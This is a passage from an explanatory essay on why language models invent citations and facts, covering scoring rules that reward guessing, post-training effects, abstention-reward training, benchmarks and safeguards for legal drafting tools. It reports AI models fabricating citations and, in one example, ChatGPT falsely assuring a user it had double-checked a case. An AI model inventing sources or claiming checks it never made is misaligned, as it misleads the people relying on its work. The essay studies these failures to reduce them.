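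*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Deliberately making the model miscalibrated reduced it. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This fits the bound, which allows fewer errors when δ is larger.

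Suppose a lawyer asks a model for the citation of an obscure appeals court decision. The model can easily get the format right, but the volume and page are arbitrary. The third series of the Federal Reporter has 999 volumes, most of them over 1,000 pages long, so the decision could start in about a million places, and the parties' names don't indicate which. Unless the model has memorized the citation, any it gives will almost certainly be wrong. "I don't know" would be a valid answer, but the legal writing that models are trained on is full of citations and seldom mentions that the writer couldn't find one.

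This explanation works less well for scientific references. Kalai and colleagues point out that a published paper usually appears in many places, such as the author's website and other papers' reference lists, so few papers should appear only once in the training text. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That would help explain why models also invent references on well-known subjects.

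The bound does not fully describe real models. It assumes that the training text has no errors, though errors there would probably lead the model to make more. The estimate based on facts seen once assumes that each fact has a single correct answer, which the model can't infer from anything else. Most importantly, the bound requires many errors only if the model is well calibrated. Base models usually are, but GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, according to OpenAI's data. The bound therefore explains how hallucination starts, but not why it persists in the assistants people use.

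### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident invention persists because of how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

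The table compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It gives their results per 100 questions and adds the score each model would get if one point were deducted for every error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |

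On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A lawyer looking for citations would be much better off with GPT-5-mini.

The remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the test's designer wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a right answer should earn 1 point, abstaining should earn 0, and an error should lose t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

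At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain and score 0. If it is 80% confident, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) A lawyer who would accept at most a 10% risk that a citation is false needs a threshold of 0.9, where an error loses 9 points.

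The rule works only if the model's confidence is a good indicator of whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, each model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

Few users state a threshold in their requests. Schwartz didn't tell ChatGPT how much a false case would harm him, and a useful assistant would have to infer from the request that the harm would be serious. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests, which state no penalty, are closer to how people use models.

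### Whether scoring is the main cause

The scoring argument proves that guessing earns more points on most tests, but this explains why models guess only if the scores also influence how developers train their models and which ones they release. Kalai and colleagues say the scores do have this influence, and it would be surprising if companies that advertise their test results ignored them.

Counting false claims can change which model looks best. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests AI agents on financial tasks. When the score covered only how well agents completed the task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first and GPT-5.6 Sol fifth. When it also counted hallucinated claims, GPT-5.6 Sol came first and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fourth. Four setups using GPT models had hallucinated claims in at most 3.1% of responses, while eight other setups had them in at least 16.5%. A developer that looked only at the original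 score would have had little reason to reduce hallucinated claims.

Naboulsi's experiments are a more direct test, because they compare models before and after post-training. They used 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects, and 12 versions of openly available models. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in fully trained ones. But base models rarely cite anything, so their low rate doesn't mean their citations are more reliable.

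The wording of the request also mattered. Asking for at least two citations raised the rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so length explains part of the effect. Schwartz asked for more cases, which is the riskier kind of request.

Two of Naboulsi's results are evidence against rewards being the main cause. First, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers and nobody scores its guesses. The odds of fabrication were ten times the base models' after this stage and 17 times after the next, which trains on people's or programs' preferences between answers. The odds then stayed level through the final stage. Second, fabrication did not rise most on obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, although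 Naboulsi had predicted that it would.

A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations gives two, even if it has to invent them. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the rewards during training.

Like tests, reward models can create bad incentives. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)*, these programs, which score a model's answers during training, can favor confident fabrication over honest uncertainty. Naboulsi built a simple judge that looked only at surface features of citations, without checking that the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, largely because that answer had more citations. Users can add to the pressure through their prompts.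 *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested? (2025)* found that praising confidence in a prompt made the model GPT-OSS-20B hedge less and give more confident wrong answers.

Scoring is therefore probably one important cause among several. It is still a good one to work on, because developers can change a scoring rule much more easily than they can fill every gap in a model's training text.

### Whether invention is inevitable

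Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no access to the world those words describe. It must always produce some continuation, and its probabilities reflect how common a wording is rather than whether a claim is true. If so, rewarding a model for abstaining can't work, because it has no basis for deciding when to abstain.

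A language model must always write something, but this does little to explain why it invents answers, since it can write "I don't know." GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and was right on about 43% of those it answered. When the instructions said that errors would not be penalized, it answered nearly all the questions, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right, judging by the change in its totals. The model evidently had some basis for deciding when to abstain.

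Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they argue that a model can't confirm on its own that a case exists. The familiarity of a case name is only a rough guide, so someone has to check an outside record or connect the model to one.

OpenAI's researchers agree that a model will never answer everything correctly, but deny that it has to hallucinate. Their example is a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything, but few people would find it useful. The bound allows such a program because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The practical difficulty is reducing invention without losing too many useful answers.

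A search tool helps because it can supply facts the model never learned, but it doesn't change the scoring. If a search for a supporting case finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

### Internal signals of knowing

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it can't answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models just before they wrote the first word of a reply, when a model has a score for every word it could write next. The researchers took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model is about to answer.

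Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average. The models were still set to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues identified the components of each model that influence whether it answers or abstains, typically about 5% of the total. A model processes text in a series of layers. The components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push toward abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Strengthening the abstaining components cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but the models also declined to answer more of the answerable questions, about 42% compared with 32% before.

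The study used fairly small models and covers only questions without an answer. A request for a case that supports a hopeless argument is such a question, but the findings may not apply to a request for the page number of a real case, which does have an answer. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced some hallucinations to misfires in the circuits that recognize names. Something similar might have happened with Varghese, since its supposed defendant, China Southern Airlines, is a real company, but nobody has tested this.

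Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell real citations from fabricated ones using the internal activity of a small model, Tülu 3 8B, as it wrote them. Given one of each, on questions it had not been trained on, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. The model therefore doesn't seem to have one general signal for falsehood that also covers fake citations.

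A developer could use this signal, which is already inside the model, to warn users about a doubtful citation, and some training methods build on such information. The signal does not establish that the model knew the citations were fake, since it might reflect something else, such as how familiar the title is.

### The author who is rarely checked

A researcher or lawyer can face a similar incentive. They are rewarded only if they submit the paper or brief, and readers seldom look up the references. A fabricated citation therefore usually benefits its author as much as a real one, and rare fines do little to change that.

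This is a stronger incentive to invent an answer than the one in SimpleQA, where a wrong answer earns nothing. It is closer to the incentive created when a person rates a model's answers without opening the sources.

Unlike a model, an author can look up the source, has promised that the document is accurate, and can consider a possible penalty before submitting it. Fining Schwartz does not by itself change the model he used. But developers can penalize a model for every error it makes on test questions with known answers, whereas courts and journals can penalize only the fabrications that somebody notices.

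## Training and tools that reduce invention

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with penalties for wrong answers. These models make up much less information, though they usually also lose some correct answers. But training can't supply the citation of a case that a model never learned, so developers also connect models to search engines and databases.

### Penalizing wrong answers but not abstention

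*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A correct answer scored +1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with a two-way reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

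The extra value matters because this kind of training compares each attempt at a question with the average of several attempts. If one attempt is "I don't know" and the other is an invented answer, both score −1 under the two-way reward, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-way reward they score 0 and −1, so training favors "I don't know". If most attempts at a question are correct, the average is close to +1 and "I don't know" falls below it, so the three-way reward also discourages abstaining on questions the model can usually answer.

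The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In every row, the model could use retrieved documents.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The model trained with the two-way reward answered nearly every question and got two in five wrong, while the model trained with the three-way reward got one in five wrong. The two-way model's accuracy was 3.7 points higher, but accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. The three-way reward prevented more than five wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

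The difference was greatest on questions that almost no method could answer. On those questions, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward gave wrong answers nearly every time.

The drop in correct answers can be larger than in the table. On MuSiQue, a harder test that requires combining several facts, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 26.1% to 15.0%. Developers can adjust the balance between wrong answers and unanswered questions by changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining on CRAG, wrong answers fell to 15.8% and unanswered questions rose to 33.7%.

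A one-point penalty for an error is still far below the nine points that would suit a lawyer who accepts at most a 10% risk of error. About a quarter of the answers the model gave on CRAG were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to follow whatever confidence target it receives, so the target could be 90% in a legal product and 50% in a quiz app. For companies that can't retrain the model they use, *I-CALM* (2026) proposes stating the rewards and penalties in the prompt.

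Heavy penalties can also stall training. If the model answers "I don't know" on every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same reward, so there is no better attempt to reinforce and the model may keep giving that answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this kind of collapse and a repair for it.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered. R-Tuning, an older method, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed on all 256 attempts. Wei and colleagues tested it on Llama with a set of school math problems. Llama solved 83.0% of them without extra training, but after R-Tuning it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%.

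### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give an answer together with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the following reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 at 0.1. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9.

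Damani and colleagues prove that this reward doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers, even though a wrong answer given with zero confidence incurs no penalty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, which gives a reward of p². An answer with an even chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence earns 0.

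Some other ways of scoring confidence would encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score about −0.19 on average, which is lower than the score for a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers depended on two passages, after removing one or both passages from two-thirds of the examples. A model trained only for correctness got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. A model trained with the Brier term added got 62.1% right, and its confidence was off by 3 points.

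The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks. On six tests unlike the training questions, the model's confidence was off by 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained only for correctness. A vendor would therefore need to test the confidence figures on legal questions before showing them to lawyers. The vendor would also have to decide how to use the figures, because a model can report 30% confidence in a citation and still put it in the brief.

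In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches. They estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and penalize high-confidence errors more than low-confidence ones. The reward for abstaining depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were correct. If five out of six were wrong, the reward is about +0.44; if five out of six were right, it is about −0.44. This addresses a problem they had observed in an existing model, which sometimes abstained on questions it could usually answer. They report that the method reduced average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

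In late 2025 OpenAI tried training a model to report its own failures. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This could help with false reports of checking, such as ChatGPT's assurance that it had double-checked Varghese, because whether a search took place is a simple fact about the conversation. It is less promising for invented citations, which a model can't always distinguish from real ones. The confession comes after the invention, so it helps only if the user reads it before relying on the answer.

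### How the leading models compare

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that, unlike most, penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the last column of the table above, and ranges from −100 to 100.

Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points but gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right.

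In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% on an earlier set of questions, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. On the earlier questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate (1%), which it could get by declining nearly every question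 it didn't know the answer to.

In the published scores, Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, gets 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the leaders, gets about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, which suits a cautious lawyer, Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about +17. Someone using a model to draft a brief from its memory alone would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

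Newer versions don't always hallucinate less. On the earlier questions, Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the overall score stayed level, though an advertisement that mentioned only accuracy would present this as progress.

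### What search adds

These scores measure what models can recall. Giving a model documents to consult often improves its results, but can also make it answer too readily. Without documents, the untrained Llama model got 40.1% of the CRAG questions right and 44.5% wrong. With documents, it got 48.8% right but 43.5% wrong, because it abstained half as often. On MuSiQue, documents raised its share of wrong answers from 64.7% to 73.0%. Search therefore works better with a model that has also learned to abstain.

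Google DeepMind (2025) scores memory and search separately in its FACTS tests. It reported that errors fell by 55% on the search questions and 35% on the memory questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

#### Errors in reference lists

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether models with web search could write correct references in BibTeX, a format many scientists use with LaTeX. For each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, they gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author, or both authors if there were two, and asked for the BibTeX entry.

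The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail. Most errors were omissions. They fabricated just 1.8% of the details, meaning that these matched neither the right paper nor any other. Page numbers were fabricated most often.

Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so when they failed, it was usually because they didn't find the right page or copied from it incorrectly. The scoring checked only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

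One remedy is a small program called clibib, which fetches a paper's record from publishers' databases. When GPT-5 and Claude could call it while they searched, their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the details that had been correct became wrong. In a second test, each model wrote its entry first, the program fetched the record, and the model then corrected the entry in a step with no other task. Across all three models, this raised accuracy to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the correct details became wrong.

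These gains are probably somewhat too large. The researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so the remedy and the key shared a source. In the second method, the program looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test's own records. In the first method, the models had to find these themselves, as would an author who remembers only a title. This difference may explain part of the second method's advantage.

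The study also tested only requests for papers that exist. It doesn't measure what a model does when someone asks for a source and there isn't one, which was Schwartz's situation.

Even so, software should copy reference details from a database whenever it can, rather than let a model write them from memory. Many drafting products could go further than Rao and Callison-Burch did and insert the record without passing it through a model again.

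#### Real sources that don't support the claim

The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they had access to a legal database. Those products date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In a newer test of legal work, the legal AI company Harvey and Artificial Analysis give AI agents 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice and compare each finished document with its source material. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule suits legal drafting because one invented holding can ruin an otherwise good brief. But the test covers AI agents on set tasks, so it doesn't update the error rates for the research products that lawyers buy.

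Retrieval fails in this way because a search finds text that resembles the request, whether or not it supports the claim. A decision that upheld a longer sentence and a decision that reversed one use nearly the same words, so a search for a reversal can easily return either. The passage it finds may also be a losing party's argument, which the court describes before rejecting it. The model then writes a sentence that fits the request but may not match the passage. Zhang and colleagues note that supplying documents doesn't ensure that a model will use them correctly. This process can produce errors like the one in Howe's brief in *Farris*, which described an upheld sentence increase as reversed.

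According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to tell users which of four faults a suspected hallucination has: a fictional citation, a fictional case name with a real case's citation, a real case with a fictional quotation, or a real case with a fictional holding. A simple search can expose all but the last.

### What a drafting product could do

A company that sells software for writing briefs, papers or grant applications knows that people will sign and submit the results. It could reasonably take several precautions that need no new research, whether or not the law requires them.

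The simplest tool links each citation to the passage it relies on. A vendor with its own database can add these links easily, and a lawyer can then compare the claim with the source in seconds. If the full text is behind a paywall, the link can at least open a record showing that the source exists.

The product should also mark any citation it hasn't matched to a source. The label should read "not found in this database" rather than "fake", because automatic checkers flag many genuine references. A mark of approval needs even more care, because if a green tick means only that a case exists, some users will take it to mean that the case supports the argument. Separate marks for the citation, the quotation and the holding would prevent this confusion.

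The marks should stay with the text when someone copies it into another document. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Reeves's two colleagues didn't know that he had taken citations from ChatGPT. A visible mark on each citation would have given them a reason to check it.

If the software finds no source, it should leave a gap and tell the user. Its hidden instructions to the model shouldn't demand a minimum number of citations, since requiring at least two citations more than doubled the fabrication rate in Naboulsi's experiments. The software should also leave gaps for missing data. A tool for writing grant applications, for example, should leave the number of patients in a pilot study blank until the investigator enters it. Because authors sometimes submit drafts with placeholders still in them, the software should list every remaining gap before it exports the document.

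A vendor may lose sales if its product leaves gaps in a draft. In a demonstration, a draft with three missing citations looks worse than a complete draft in which those three are invented. Buyers can correct this by asking vendors how often their products cite something false, as well as how often they finish the task.

Finally, the product could record which database it searched for each citation, when it searched, what it found, and whether a person opened the source. Ordinary software should write this record, because a model can generate an account of a check that never happened. The five lawyers who signed the briefs in *Lexos* could have seen from such a record that nobody had opened the cases. It would also help an author show what happened if a file conversion corrupted the references. But the record can't show whether anyone who opened a source read it. It could also reveal a lawyer's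 confidential research, so the customer should control who sees it.

A general chatbot can't reasonably be expected to do all of this, because it may have no access to a legal database. It can still search before it gives a citation and mark the citations it didn't look up.

The evidence for these measures is indirect. The BibTeX study supports copying details from a database, and the maze experiments on over-reliance suggest that people catch more errors when checking is easy. But nobody appears to have measured whether links, marks, gaps or records reduce the number of fabricated claims in submitted documents. Each measure is easy enough to adopt without waiting for that evidence, but vendors shouldn't advertise it as proven.

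### Whether people check less when errors are rare

A more reliable tool gives its users less reason to check, which can offset the improvement. Suppose 10% of a tool's citations are false and its users catch nine in ten of them. One citation in 100 is then false and uncaught. If a better tool gets only 2% wrong but its users catch only half of those, the rate is still one in 100.

Nobody knows whether professionals relax this much. The existing experiments on over-reliance don't follow the same people as their tools improve.

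The trends in real documents don't settle the question either. Charlotin's count of new court cases fell during 2026, while the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference was still rising early that year. That share may have risen because more scientists started using AI or because they were checking less, and many of the papers were probably drafted with older models.

A vendor could test whether people check less when a tool makes fewer errors. It could randomly assign lawyers to versions of a drafting tool with different error rates, in a training exercise where no document reaches a court. After several weeks, it could plant the same false citations in every group's drafts and count how many each group missed. If the lawyers with the more reliable tool missed more, the vendor would know that it also had to make the remaining errors easier to see.
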